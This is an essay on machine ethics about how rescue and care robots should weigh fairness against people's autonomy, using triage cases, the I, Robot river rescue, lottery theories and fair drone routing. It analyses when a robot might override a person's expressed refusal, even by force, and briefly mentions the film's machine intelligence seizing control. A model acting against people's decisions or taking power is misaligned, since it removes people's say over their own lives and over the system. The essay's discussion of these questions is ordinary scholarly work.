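# How robots should weigh fairness against respect for autonomy when allocating scarce resources or rescue priorities

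## Two values and the robots that must weigh them

A robot that helps people will sometimes have less help to give than people need. It may have one stretcher for two casualties, or a single load of water for several villages. Its designers must decide the order in which it helps people, and most people would want that order to be fair. Fairness means giving each person's claim its due, either in what they receive or in their chance of receiving it. But the people waiting may refuse the robot, send it to someone else or insist on going first. Respect for autonomy means letting a competent, informed and uncoerced person make the decisions that are theirs to make. How a robot should weigh these two values is a problem in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines that act ethically, and it draws on much older arguments about medicine, rescue and the distribution of scarce goods.

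In a hypothetical case, an apartment block has collapsed beside a flooding river, and a rescue robot has time to reach only one of two people before the water does. A woman is lying in the stairwell with a beam across her leg. She is awake, understands what the robot tells her about the water, and can explain what will happen if it leaves. A man in the basement has stopped answering. The robot's software estimates that the woman has a 60% chance of surviving if the robot goes to her, and that the man has a 40% chance if it goes to him. Whoever it leaves will drown. The woman tells the robot to go to the man.

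Her instruction combines several questions, including who has the stronger claim. A person's claim is a reason to help them that rests on what the helper owes them. If the woman is a nurse who could treat other survivors, saving her would be useful, but it is doubtful that anybody owes her a rescue for that reason. Under the World Medical Association's 1994 statement on disasters, quoted in *Ethical Dilemmas in Disaster Medicine* (Karadag and Hakan, 2012), doctors should choose between patients solely on medical status. Even under this rule, the choice is open to argument. Both people will die without help, so their needs are equal, but theories of allocation disagree about whether the woman's better odds strengthen her claim or only make an attempt to save her more likely to succeed.

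The woman, if she is competent, can refuse rescue and can release the robot from whatever it owes her, which is called a waiver. Competence here means only that she can understand, weigh and communicate this decision now. She cannot accept or decline rescue for the man, and if the robot then found a child in the lift shaft with a stronger claim than his, her preference for the basement would not bind it. The man has made no decision himself. The Association's Lisbon declaration allows doctors to presume that an unconscious patient with no legal representative at hand consents to urgent treatment, unless the patient has firmly refused it beforehand, and a rescuer would presumably reason about the man in the same way.

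A robot overrides a person when it acts against their expressed decision. It would override the woman if it ignored her and went on lifting the beam, and also if it strapped her to a stretcher while she fought, though using force surely needs a stronger justification than ignoring her does. According to Karadag and Hakan, human responders who meet a refusal assess the victim's mental state, continue treatment if they have any doubt about it, and otherwise try to persuade the victim. If a competent patient still refuses, responders must accept the refusal, even if the patient dies. In the stairwell, every minute the robot spends persuading the woman delays its help to the man.

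### A person's autonomy and a robot's

Machine ethics concerns how machines themselves behave, whereas ethicists had long written about what people do with computers. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe its aim as making sure that machines behave acceptably towards the people who use them. They adopt the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has good conduct built in by its designer, who might, for instance, make a robot incapable of leaving a conscious casualty. An explicit ethical agent represents the principles themselves and works out from them what to do. Anderson and Anderson prefer the explicit kind, largely because it can justify a choice by citing the principle behind it, which in the flooded building would matter a good deal to the family of whoever drowned.

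Engineers and ethicists use the word "autonomy" for different things, which causes confusion in this field. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to perform its intended tasks, based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention. "Unsupervised operation" would be a clearer name for this. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* finds that researchers in that area, when they have been precise, have mostly treated autonomy as a single scale of human involvement.

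A person's autonomy is self-government, a richer idea than a robot's autonomy. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, identifies two kinds of condition that philosophical accounts typically share. A person needs certain abilities, such as critical reflection on their own values, and the values they act on must be their own, not the product of manipulation or coercion. Autonomy is also a moral principle that others must respect, mainly by seeking consent. Nobody has a comparable duty towards a machine's autonomy, at least for now.

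A robot's own autonomy and its respect for human autonomy vary independently. A robot with no operator might go to the basement because the woman asked it to, while a robot under close remote control might drag her out against her will. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls have worried that as machines gain autonomy, people may lose it, as though the total were fixed. Formosa thinks the effects are more varied, as the stairwell example also suggests.

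Supervision still matters because it determines who makes the choice. In the terms Formosa uses, a medic is "in the loop" if the robot reports both casualties and waits for her to pick one, "on the loop" if the robot will set off by itself unless she intervenes, and "out of the loop" if she has no say.

### The four principles

Much of this work borrows its moral vocabulary from medicine. In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which organises the subject around four principles:

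- Respect for autonomy: do not interfere with a patient's own competent decisions.
- Beneficence: promote the patient's welfare.
- Non-maleficence: do no harm.
- Justice: share benefits and burdens fairly.

Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in the case at hand.

Beauchamp and Childress separated non-maleficence from beneficence, which the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for research on human subjects, had combined. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts that they held duties not to injure people to be more stringent than duties to benefit them. A rescue robot that never reaches the man in the basement has failed to benefit him, but one that brings the ceiling down on him while digging towards the woman has harmed him, which is more serious even though he dies in both cases.

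The list is unranked. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, two early critics, complained that the principles come from rival moral theories, have no systematic relation to one another and so often lead to conflicting conclusions. Beauchamp and Childress accept that the principles will conflict and want them balanced when they do. But *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments, points out that this leaves the difficult question of what would make one balance more legitimate than another. A person can use judgement where the principles are vague, but a programmer has to write some answer into the code.

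According to *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum*, the four principles of medical ethics were meant to carry equal weight, but autonomy has become dominant in Western ethics. This may be partly because the standard case in medical ethics involves one patient. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments*, for example, sets justice aside, partly for brevity and partly on the ground that a clinician's obligations to an individual patient can be discussed separately from the wider population.

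In machine ethics, Anderson and Anderson demonstrated their approach on the case of a patient who refuses a recommended treatment. Their system weighed autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence, but not justice, since nobody else was waiting for the treatment.

Disasters change how much weight each value should get. Triage sorts casualties by urgency and prospects when responders cannot treat everyone at once, and according to Karadag and Hakan, it should give the highest priority to beneficence and justice. They add that a physician who allocates scarce resources may sometimes have to put justice before a patient's autonomy. So a designer who gives a rescue robot the weighting used at the bedside is borrowing from a setting that lacked the hardest part of the robot's problem, which is that other casualties need help at the same time.

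### Telling the conflicts apart

Fairness conflicts with autonomy when a robot can give one person their due only by acting against someone else's decision about a matter that is theirs to decide. For example, a man lying in a narrow passage refuses to let anyone move him, and the robot cannot get past him to reach a woman with a stronger claim to help. Two other kinds of conflict are often mistaken for this one.

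Autonomy can conflict with the person's own welfare, as when a competent patient tells a robot to stop reminding her about a medicine she needs, though nobody else stands to lose. Fairness can conflict with total benefit even when no one's decision is at issue. For example, a robot might deliver the most water by serving only the nearest villages, leaving a remote one with none.

The distinction matters because an argument that settles one conflict may do little to settle another. Objections to paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good, give the patient a strong case for stopping the reminders. They give the man in the passage a much weaker case, because the robot would not be moving him for his own good, and the woman behind him would bear the consequences of his refusal.

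The opening case is less of a clash between fairness and autonomy than it seems. Even if the woman in the stairwell has the stronger claim, she has given it up, so the robot can go to the basement without wronging her. Obeying her reduces total benefit, since the expected number of survivors falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and it gravely harms her own welfare, since she will die. These losses may be reasons for the robot to hesitate, but it is hard to see how either is unfair to anyone.

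If she instead says "stay with me" when the man has the stronger claim, the case looks more like a real conflict between fairness and autonomy. But she is asking for the robot's time, which is not hers alone to allot. An order to a robot is not automatically an exercise of autonomy in the sense that calls for respect. The 2004 film *I, Robot* has an example, which Grau (2010) discusses for other reasons in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*. Near the end, the detective Del Spooner orders a robot to save his colleague Susan Calvin when it is about to help him defeat the machine intelligence that has seized control. Spooner may be right to want this, but Calvin's rescue and everyone else's future are not his private affairs, so his order has to be judged on its merits.

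Machine ethicists know the film better for an earlier rescue, which sets fairness against total benefit. Two cars have gone into a river. A robot saves Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, and leaves a young girl whose chance is 11%. Spooner hates robots from then on. Grau asks whether the robot miscalculated, given that the girl had more life ahead of her and probably more people to miss her. It is possible, but her survival would have to be worth about four times as much as his (45 divided by 11) for saving her to have the higher expected value. Years of life alone would not make up that difference. If he had 40 years left and she had 70, the expected totals would be 18 years for him and 7.7 for her.

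Grau suspects that Spooner objects to the calculating itself, whatever the result. One can also put the complaint in terms of fairness, because a rule of always saving the person with the better odds gives no chance to people in the girl's position, even though she had some chance of living.

Real triage meets a similar objection. The World Medical Association wants doctors to set priorities that save the most lives. Karadag and Hakan cite Sztajnkrycer and colleagues, who argued in 2006 that disaster triage maximises the benefit to society at the expense of individual needs, and that modern society may not accept this. Sztajnkrycer's group also doubted that resources are often scarce enough to justify such triage, even in events that the public regards as disasters. If this empirical claim is right, a robot that switches to disaster rules too early sacrifices people unnecessarily.

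### What robots do at the end of 2026

Robots that choose alone whom to save remain mostly thought experiments. The machines that exist, in service or on trial, do humbler work.

In November 2026 a University of Maryland team won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, with drones and robot dogs that located and examined casualties. The robots sent their readings to software that, according to Herschbach (2026), infers each casualty's condition and evacuation priority. Medics then decided whom to treat or evacuate first, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). Tech Briefs' *Inside DARPA's Push to Reinvent Battlefield Triage* contrasts practical tools like these, which keep humans in control, with "futuristic rescue robots".

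Robots also carry goods. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that testers consider DARPA's unsupervised ground vehicles ready to haul food, ammunition and other supplies. Machines were already reminding patients to take their medicines when Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2007. Their later article, *Robot Be Good*, warns that robots for the elderly may face ethical dilemmas in seemingly everyday situations. A patient's refusal to take a pill can create such a dilemma.

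None of these machines has to decide what to do in the stairwell, but they already raise parts of the same problem. A ranking of casualties is an allocation rule even if a human acts on it, and a medic with thirty coloured pins on a tablet and very little time will probably follow the colours. Tucker (2026) reports in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* that the Maryland robot dogs converse with the people they find, so an injured person could already tell one of them to go and help somebody else. The designers' choices months earlier determine whether the medic receives that request and whether it changes the colour of the pin.

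## What makes an allocation fair when not everyone can be helped

A robot that colours the pins on a medic's tablet needs a rule for ranking casualties. Doctors and philosophers have proposed many rules, and they lead to different choices even in a case as small as the river rescue in *I, Robot*. The robot has time to try to save only one of two people, and the other will drown. Its attempt would have a 45% chance of saving Spooner, a detective, or an 11% chance of saving a girl named Sarah.

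Spooner does not dispute these figures. In the dialogue, which KDnuggets' *Asimov's 4th Law of Robotics* reprints, he admits that he was the logical choice, then says of the girl's odds, "11% is more than enough." He seems to mean that a rescuer should stop comparing odds once each person has a real chance. He makes a separate complaint, about who she was, when he calls her somebody's baby.

The robot could choose one person outright or draw lots, with whatever weights its designers chose. The table gives the main options. The 80 to 20 lottery makes each person's chance of selection proportional to their odds of survival if selected (45 to 11). Reversing those weights gives both people about the same overall chance of living.

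| What the robot does | Spooner's chance of living | Sarah's chance of living | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Spooner | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Draws lots, about 80 to 20 in Spooner's favour | 36% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Tosses a coin | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.28 |
| Draws lots, about 80 to 20 in Sarah's favour | 9% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Goes to Sarah | 0% | 11% | 0.11 |

### Saving the most lives

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) think the rule of saving the most lives needs little defence. Each life is valuable, and a rescuer who follows the rule never has to compare the value of different people's lives. Under this rule, the robot at the river should save Spooner. That would still be true if Sarah's car held four children, each with an 11% chance of survival, and the robot could try to save them all at once (0.44 expected survivors).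 With a fifth child in the car, the robot should try to save the children instead (0.55 expected survivors).

On this view Spooner's complaint is mistaken, unless he means that the robot should have counted something else, such as years of life. Counting years would favour Sarah only if she stood to gain more than about 4.1 times as many as he did. If she had 70 years ahead of her, he would need to have fewer than about 17, as a man in his eighties might.

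Saving the most lives can also conflict with saving the most years of life. Persad and colleagues imagine a choice between one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Choosing the three saves more people but half as many years, and Persad and colleagues find it unclear which matters more.

The main objection to both ways of counting is that a total doesn't show who gets what. Someone whose odds are poor in almost every emergency, perhaps because of frailty or a disability, could lose every such comparison without lowering the total.

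### Equal chances

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that a rescuer can add up deaths. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would treat the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek replies that the five deaths are worse for the five, but David's death is worse for David, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as his. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

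Taurek supposes that David owns the drug. David could then take it himself without wronging the other five, who have no claim on it. Taurek reasons that if David may put his own survival first, another owner with no special obligations to anyone may give the drug to David. He concludes that there is no general duty to save the five. In his view, a rescuer who cares equally about all six has no reason to prefer either side, so Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side.

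The weak point in Taurek's argument is the step from David to the rescuer. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, tests it on a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm. If a man may save his own arm and let a stranger die, then by Taurek's reasoning a bystander may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die, and Taurek accepts this. Parfit asks whether any difference between the man and the bystander could block the inference. One obvious difference is that the arm belongs to the man. Many people think we have some special permission to protect our own bodies, and neither a bystander nor, surely, a robot acquires it by taking an interest in someone else's body.

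Tossing a coin would partly answer Spooner's complaint, since Sarah had as much to lose as he did and the robot gave her no chance. But because his rescue is more likely to succeed, a coin toss would still leave him about four times as likely to live as Sarah. To equalise their chances of surviving, the robot would have to weight the lottery heavily in her favour and usually attempt the rescue more likely to fail. Expected survivors would then drop to 0.18, which is a large sacrifice for equality.

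Taurek treats shared resources differently. In his example, a volcano is erupting on an island with many people at the north end and a handful in the south, and a Coast Guard captain has the only ship. Taurek grants that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship belongs to everyone, and everyone could have agreed beforehand to a policy of saving the larger group, because it would give each person the best chance of rescue if they didn't know where they would be during an eruption. A fire service's robot is much more like this ship than like David's drug, so this case matters more for robots than Taurek's main argument does.

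The same reasoning favours Spooner. Suppose people choose the robot's policy before they know whether they will be in his position or Sarah's, with an even chance of each. Anyone who wanted to live would choose a robot that rescues whoever has the better odds, because that gives them a 22.5% chance of living, compared with 14% if the robot tosses a coin.

However, Taurek also points out that a minority who live permanently in the south know that a policy of saving the larger group will usually leave them behind. They can fairly deny that the policy gives their survival equal weight. People whose age or disability lowers their odds in most rescues are in much the same position. So the argument from prior agreement depends on the assumption that anyone could face bad odds, which is truer of some emergencies than others.

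### Numbers as tie-breakers

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon wanted to justify saving the larger group without adding up losses. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, summarises their objection to deciding by coin toss. Suppose a rescuer is choosing between two people when a third appears beside one of them. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the third person's presence has made no difference, as though she did not matter. Kamm and Scanlon hold that equal claims on opposite sides balance each other, and that the third person's claim breaks the tie because nothing balances it.

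This suits Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory in which the justification of a principle depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it. Otsuka notes in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* that Scanlon therefore rejects combining different people's claims. The newcomer can object to the coin toss on her own behalf.

Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, argues that the complaint against the coin toss, that an additional person makes no difference, also applies to saving the greater number. If three people need rescue on one side and one on the other, the rescuer saves the three. If somebody then joins the lone person, the rescuer still saves the three, so the newcomer has made no difference. Scanlon could reply that the newcomer would have made a difference if the numbers had been closer. But a supporter of the coin toss can similarly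 reply that the newcomer would have made a difference if her side had been empty.

In the river case, there is one person on each side. If their claims to rescue are equal, only the gap of 34 percentage points in their odds remains to break the tie. But the argument for tie-breaking depended on an additional person whose complaint the rescuer ignored, and here there is no additional person. Followers of Kamm and Scanlon who want the robot to save Spooner therefore need a further argument that his better odds strengthen his claim. Without one, they should apparently accept Spooner's complaint and toss a coin.

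### Weighted lotteries

A proportional lottery gives the larger group a better chance of rescue without making it certain. With one person on each side, the chances are 50–50. Adding a second person to one side makes them 67–33, and adding a third makes them 75–25. If someone then joins the lone person, they become 60–40. Saunders sees the fact that each added person changes the chances as an advantage over both the coin toss and the tie-breaking rule.

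Jens Timmermann's "individualist lottery", which Adams describes, gives similar results. Each person has an equal chance of winning. The rescuer must save the winner, and then saves anyone else in the winner's group. Larger groups are more likely to be saved because they have more members who could win, though nobody counts the group as such.

Hirose (2007), in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases*, objects that a rescuer should distribute the good of being saved, not chances of it. Saunders reports his example of two hungry people and two loaves. Tossing one coin for both loaves gives each person an equal chance, but giving each person one loaf is clearly fairer. Saunders accepts this but replies that lotteries are for goods that cannot be split, such as a rescue.

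Hirose also has a more technical objection. Suppose A is alone and B and C are together. If B and C may pool their chances, drawing lots for who will be saved gives them a two-thirds chance. But the same pooling gives an absurd result if the rescuer draws lots for who will *not* be saved. Drawing either B or C would then mean that neither is saved, so A would survive two times in three. If B and C may not pool their chances, Hirose thinks the rescuer should toss a coin.

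Saunders answers with a lottery in two stages:

1. The rescuer draws one of the three as the person to leave. If it is A (one third), no conflict remains, and the rescuer saves B and C.
2. If it is B or C (two thirds), the rescuer tosses a coin between A and the one still in the running. A therefore wins one time in three overall.
3. When B or C wins the toss, the rescuer picks up the other as well, since this costs A nothing.

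B and C end up with a two-in-three chance of being saved and A with a one-in-three chance, just as in the proportional lottery. This reply is neat because nobody pools anything at the start, and the pair's advantage comes from a step A has no reason to object to. But a weighted lottery could still lead a rescuer to save one person and let a million die, which remains uncomfortable. Saunders says that advocates can either deny that this outcome is worse, as Taurek would, or let the greater good override fairness. The second option seems much more plausible to me, and I doubt most people facing the million would find the first convincing.

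Adams raises a problem that a searching robot would often face. A swimmer sees one person on one rock and two on another, holds a proportional lottery to decide which rock to swim to, and the lone person wins. On the way, he notices a third person on the crowded rock, so he holds a new lottery at 25–75, and the crowded rock wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock, which makes two against four. These are the proportions of the first lottery, so on what Adams considers the most natural version of the view, its result stands and he must turn back to the less crowded rock. But adding one person to each side should not reverse his duty. Timmermann's lottery avoids this by requiring a new draw whenever new people appear. A robot that found survivors one at a time would then keep redrawing, and might keep changing direction, which would delay the rescue.

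When each car holds one person, a lottery weighted by headcount gives both people an equal chance. The 80 to 20 lottery has to be justified differently, by weighting each person's chance according to the strength of their claim.

### Claims in proportion to their strength

John Broome's essay "Fairness" (1990) could supply that justification if better odds give someone a stronger claim. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome's theory holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Fairness in this sense is entirely comparative, so when two people have equal claims to a rescue that only one can have, the perfectly fair course is to rescue neither, as a robot would have done by leaving both Spooner and Sarah in their sinking cars.

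Broome does not recommend this. He treats satisfying people's claims as a separate requirement that can outweigh fairness. A lottery is a compromise between the two requirements. It is unfair that one person gets the good and the other does not, but each receives an equal chance as a kind of "surrogate satisfaction". Sometimes satisfying claims matters more than the fairness a lottery provides. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway.

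Saunders finds it counter-intuitive that letting everyone die could be the fairest option. He prefers to define fairness as equal consideration of everyone's claims, which gives a rescuer reason to save someone. In the river case, he and Broome disagree mainly about what "fairness" means, since Broome would also send the robot into the water.

It is harder to decide what people have a claim to. Piller raises this question about young and old patients, and it also arises in the river case. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, Sarah's is stronger because she has lived fewer years. If they have a claim to a rescue attempt, hers and Spooner's are equal. If the strength of a claim depends on the expected benefit, his is stronger. Depending on which account is right, Broome's formula would give Sarah the better chance in the lottery, give them equal chances or give Spooner the better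 chance, but the formula does not settle which account to use.

### Is fairness a separate value?

The economist Peter Diamond devised a test case in 1967, which Piller recounts. Two people would benefit equally from a good that only one can have. If only total expected benefit matters, giving the good to either person outright is exactly as good as tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it was fair. If he was right, fairness is more than a means of producing benefit, since the coin toss adds no expected benefit.

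Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that anyone is owed a coin toss, even between equal claims. He rejects the idea that a chance is itself a benefit. Suppose you need rescue, and the rescuer will either toss a coin or save whoever's name is already on a slip of paper. If you think the name is equally likely to be yours, you have no self-interested reason to pay for the coin toss. And if you drown, having lost a fair lottery doesn't make it any better. Henning concludes that chances matter only as weights in working out what people can expect, and that treating them as additional goods double-counts them.

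This is a strong argument against surrogate satisfaction, but there are other reasons to use lotteries. Henning allows that they can be practical and can relieve people of hard choices. Robots add another reason, because a program applies the same tie-breaking rule in every rescue, while a human who picks on a whim may pick differently next time. If the program chooses the first casualty on its list, for example, whatever determines the order of the list will determine who dies. A random draw prevents that pattern, even if no individual has a claim to a draw.

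The case for a lottery weakens as claims become less equal. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that the number of people saved matters but that the value of a coin toss can outweigh it, as it might in a choice between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. Persad and colleagues call it inappropriate to choose at random between someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months.

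A reasonable way to judge a lottery here is by how much it lowers the expected number of survivors. If Spooner had a 45% chance of survival and Sarah 43%, a coin toss would lower it by 0.01, and the robot's estimates would probably not be accurate to two percentage points anyway. With the film's figures, a coin toss lowers it by 0.17 and the 80 to 20 lottery by 0.07. Someone could still insist that the robot owed Sarah a one-in-five chance of being chosen, but they would have to accept that when she won, Spooner would die and the attempt to save her would fail about nine times in ten.

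### Priority to the worst off

Spooner's remark that Sarah was somebody's baby may be about her youth. If they both died, she would lose far more of a normal life than he would. Many people think a fair allocation gives priority to whoever is worst off, but who that is depends on how one measures being worst off.

Under maximin, the robot chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best. The two rescues tie on chances of survival, because whoever the robot leaves has no chance. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next worst-off person, who has a 45% chance if the robot goes to Spooner and 11% if it goes to Sarah. So leximin picks Spooner, the person with the better odds, which is slightly odd for a rule meant to protect the disadvantaged.

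If the robot can choose by lottery, maximin favours the draw that gives Sarah and Spooner each a 9% chance of survival, because any other draw would leave one of them with a lower chance. The answer changes again if maximin is applied to whole lives. Suppose that Sarah is 10, Spooner is 40 and each would live to 80 if the rescue succeeded. If the robot goes to Spooner, Sarah dies at 10. If it goes to Sarah, her expected lifespan rises to 17.7 years and Spooner dies at 40. Sarah has the shorter expected life in both cases, so under maximin the robot should go to her.

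Maximin would also send the robot to Sarah if her chance were 1% and Spooner's were 99%. The standard difficulty with maximin is that any gain to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who are better off. Persad and colleagues note that John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives special importance to the worst off, thought such strict priority unsuitable for distributing particular resources. A milder view, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off people but allows large enough benefits to others to exceed them. Prioritarianism doesn't specify how much extra weight to give, but with the same ages, the robot should go to Sarah if a year of life for her counts at least 2.3 times as much as a year for Spooner (18 expected years for him against 7.7 for her).

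### Urgency and queues

Emergency departments often treat the sickest patients first, meaning those with the worst prospects if nobody treats them. This practice fits the widespread feeling that we must rescue people in immediate danger, and it works well when the shortage is temporary. If Spooner could cling to a branch for ten minutes, the robot should probably try Sarah first and come back for him.

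In the film, neither Sarah nor Spooner can wait, so urgency gives no reason to choose one over the other. Sarah's 11% measures how likely a rescue is to work, not how much she needs one, since both will die without it. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first when scarcity is lasting. Giving a liver to today's sickest patient may leave none for someone whose progressive disease will make them just as ill next year, and the timing of an illness seems a poor reason to let someone die.

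The World Medical Association's Lisbon declaration, which Karadag and Hakan quote, entitles patients to a fair selection procedure based on medical criteria. This gives the designer little guidance, because urgency and prognosis are both medical facts and choosing between them is a moral decision. Persad and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that no medical criteria for allocation are free of values.

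First come, first served needs even less information. The American Thoracic Society defended it for intensive care beds as a "natural lottery", and it spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to a later arrival. A robot that followed the rule would help whichever casualty it reached first. Spooner could then complain only if the robot had swum past Sarah to reach him.

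Persad and colleagues argue that queues are not random. Wealthier and better-connected people hear about a scarce treatment sooner, travel faster and can more easily spare the time to wait. If a robot is delivering water, the first people in the queue might be those with a charged phone and a signal. If it is searching a collapsed building, the first person it reaches might be whoever was nearest the entrance, which is closer to luck. The fairness of first-come, first-served therefore depends on how people came to be first.

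### How medicine combines the principles

Hospitals rarely rely on one principle. Ghanbari, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 Iranian clinicians, medical ethicists and clerics for *Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage*. All of them gave weight to urgent need, and more than half also gave weight to the chance of survival. Some would use a lottery or a queue only as a last resort, to choose between casualties of the same priority.

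Persad and colleagues distinguish two kinds of principle to decide which belong in such a mixture. An *insufficient* principle leaves out something that matters, but it can still be part of a larger system. A *flawed* principle includes an irrelevant consideration, which makes any system that uses it flawed too. They count saving the most lives, prognosis, lotteries and priority to the young as insufficient, and they count "first come, first served" and "sickest first" as flawed.

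They use this test to criticise the points systems that allocated organs in the United States when they wrote. These systems weighted waiting time, urgency and prognosis differently depending on the organ. Well-off patients joined several waiting lists, and some transplant centres misrepresented how sick their patients were. They also criticise systems that maximise quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year with moderately impaired mobility counted as 0.85 of a healthy year. A person who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else.

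Two further principles concern usefulness. Persad and colleagues would give priority to people whose work saves others, such as vaccine makers, but only in some public health emergencies. They are more cautious about rewarding past conduct, which raises the separate problem of fault. In the 1960s, Seattle's dialysis committees showed the danger of judging social worth, with a policy that favoured parents and churchgoers.

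Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines priority to the young, prognosis, saving the most lives and lotteries. In emergencies it also considers how useful people are to others. It gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40, and lower ones to infants and the old. They argue that a young adult has plans and a developed personality that an infant lacks, and has received years of care and education that an early death would waste. They reject the charge of ageism because everyone passes through each age, so a 65-year-old has already had the priority that a 25-year-old has now. This reply is less persuasive for a 65-year-old who didn't need treatment at 25 and so never benefited from that priority.

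In the river case, the system would probably send the robot to Spooner, even though it favours the young. Sarah, at 10, would fall just below the favoured ages, while Spooner, at 40, would be at their upper edge, and his prognosis is four times better. The result is uncertain because Persad and colleagues draw the priority curve without numbers and describe their system as a framework and "not an algorithm". They leave open how much weight prognosis should have relative to age, and when two people are close enough for a lottery. A robot's designers would have to settle these points in advance, whereas a doctor can settle them at the bedside.

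## Fairness rules a robot can compute

Several researchers have written fairness rules precise enough for a machine to run. They had to settle details that the philosophical versions leave open, such as what the robot is sharing out and over what period.

### A search route that favours students

*Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary earthquake in Oxford, after which a drone takes off from the central fire station to look for victims. The drone can cover only a limited distance before it must return to recharge. Its planner doesn't know where the victims are, so it uses 2011 census data to send the drone where many people live.

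The obvious plan is for the drone to search the crowded centre of Oxford thoroughly, covering about one square kilometre around its base. Many students live there, so more than half of the people on this route are aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the whole city. Older residents live further out and more thinly spread, so the drone can reach most of them only on a later flight. Brandão and colleagues call this indirect discrimination, meaning a policy that does not target any group but has worse effects on one. A search route can disadvantage people in the same way as the order of a list, because those who live near the base come first.

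Not every such inequality is unfair, but this one is hard to defend because disaster responders are supposed to attend first to the people most at risk, and healthy 22-year-olds can probably survive longer without help than older people can. A harder case would be a route that reached the people most at risk but found mostly white residents because they lived slightly nearer the station. Brandão and colleagues say supporters of affirmative action would still object to that route because it would reinforce inequalities that housing markets and urban policy created over generations.

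### From principles to formulas

Brandão and colleagues translate five principles into instructions for a route planner. Most can apply either to places, by counting the robot's visits, or to groups, by checking who it finds.

| Principle | Rule for places | Rule for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | None given | Each group's share of the people found equals its share of the city |
| Rawlsian (maximin) | Maximise visits to the least-visited region | Maximise the share of the least-represented group |
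| Sufficientarian (everyone gets enough) | Visit chosen regions at least a set number of times | Keep every group's share above a set minimum |
| Prioritarian | Maximise the sum of the square roots of the visits | Maximise the sum of the square roots of the shares |
| Affirmative action | Visit one region a set number of times as often as another | Match a target mix, such as 20% younger and 80% older people |

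The square roots in the prioritarian rule give extra weight to regions the robot has rarely visited. A region's first visit adds 1 to the total, while its tenth adds only about 0.16.

Brandão and colleagues describe their Rawlsian rule for groups as maximising the chance of being found for the group least likely to be found, but their formula maximises that group's share of the people found. Suppose a town has 900 younger and 100 older residents. One route finds 90 younger and 10 older people, so everybody has a one-in-ten chance of being found. A second route finds 50 younger and 10 older people. The second route finds 40 fewer people and leaves the older residents no better off, but the formula ranks it higher because their share of the people found rises from 10% to about 17%.

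Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. The prioritarian rule for groups has the same defect. Both rules score highest when all groups have equal shares, even if some groups make up only a small part of the city's population. A programmer could fix this by dividing the number found in each group by the group's size, but someone who had read only the verbal definition would not know that the rules needed fixing.

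### What fairness cost in Oxford

Brandão and colleagues simulated only two kinds of target, demographic parity and equal shares, so it is unknown how much the other rules would reduce the number of people found in Oxford. For age parity, they searched for routes that no other route beat on both the number of people found and how closely their ages matched the city's mix. This set of best compromises is called a Pareto front, and the operator reviews it and picks a route.

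On these routes, between 17% and 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24, much closer to the city's 15%. The route that found the most people, about 33,000, found slightly more than the thorough search of the centre, because it passed through crowded areas of both younger and older residents. The first large improvement in fairness therefore didn't reduce the number of people found. Getting closer to parity did, because the drone had to travel further between older people's homes, and no route achieved parity exactly.

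Equal shares worked badly. When the target was the same number of people from every age band, the closest route was 0.46 away, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the opposite. For ethnic groups the distance was 0.7. The age target made little sense anyway, since some census bands cover two years and others ten. For gender, Brandão and colleagues compared parity with a strict 50–50 split, and the 50–50 route found fewer men and fewer women. Under Broome's theory, that route might be fairer, but he would surely not recommend it.

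Even a well-chosen target is difficult to compute. Standard route planners add up a separate cost for each cell of the map, but a cell's effect on the mix of people found depends on the rest of the route. For example, a street of students improves the mix if the route has so far passed mainly pensioners, but worsens it if the route has passed mainly students. Brandão and colleagues tried scoring each cell by how closely its residents matched the city average, so that standard planners could be used. The resulting routes found a similar number of people but were about twice as far from parity. Such a planner can guarantee the route with the best total score, but that route may not be the one closest to parity.

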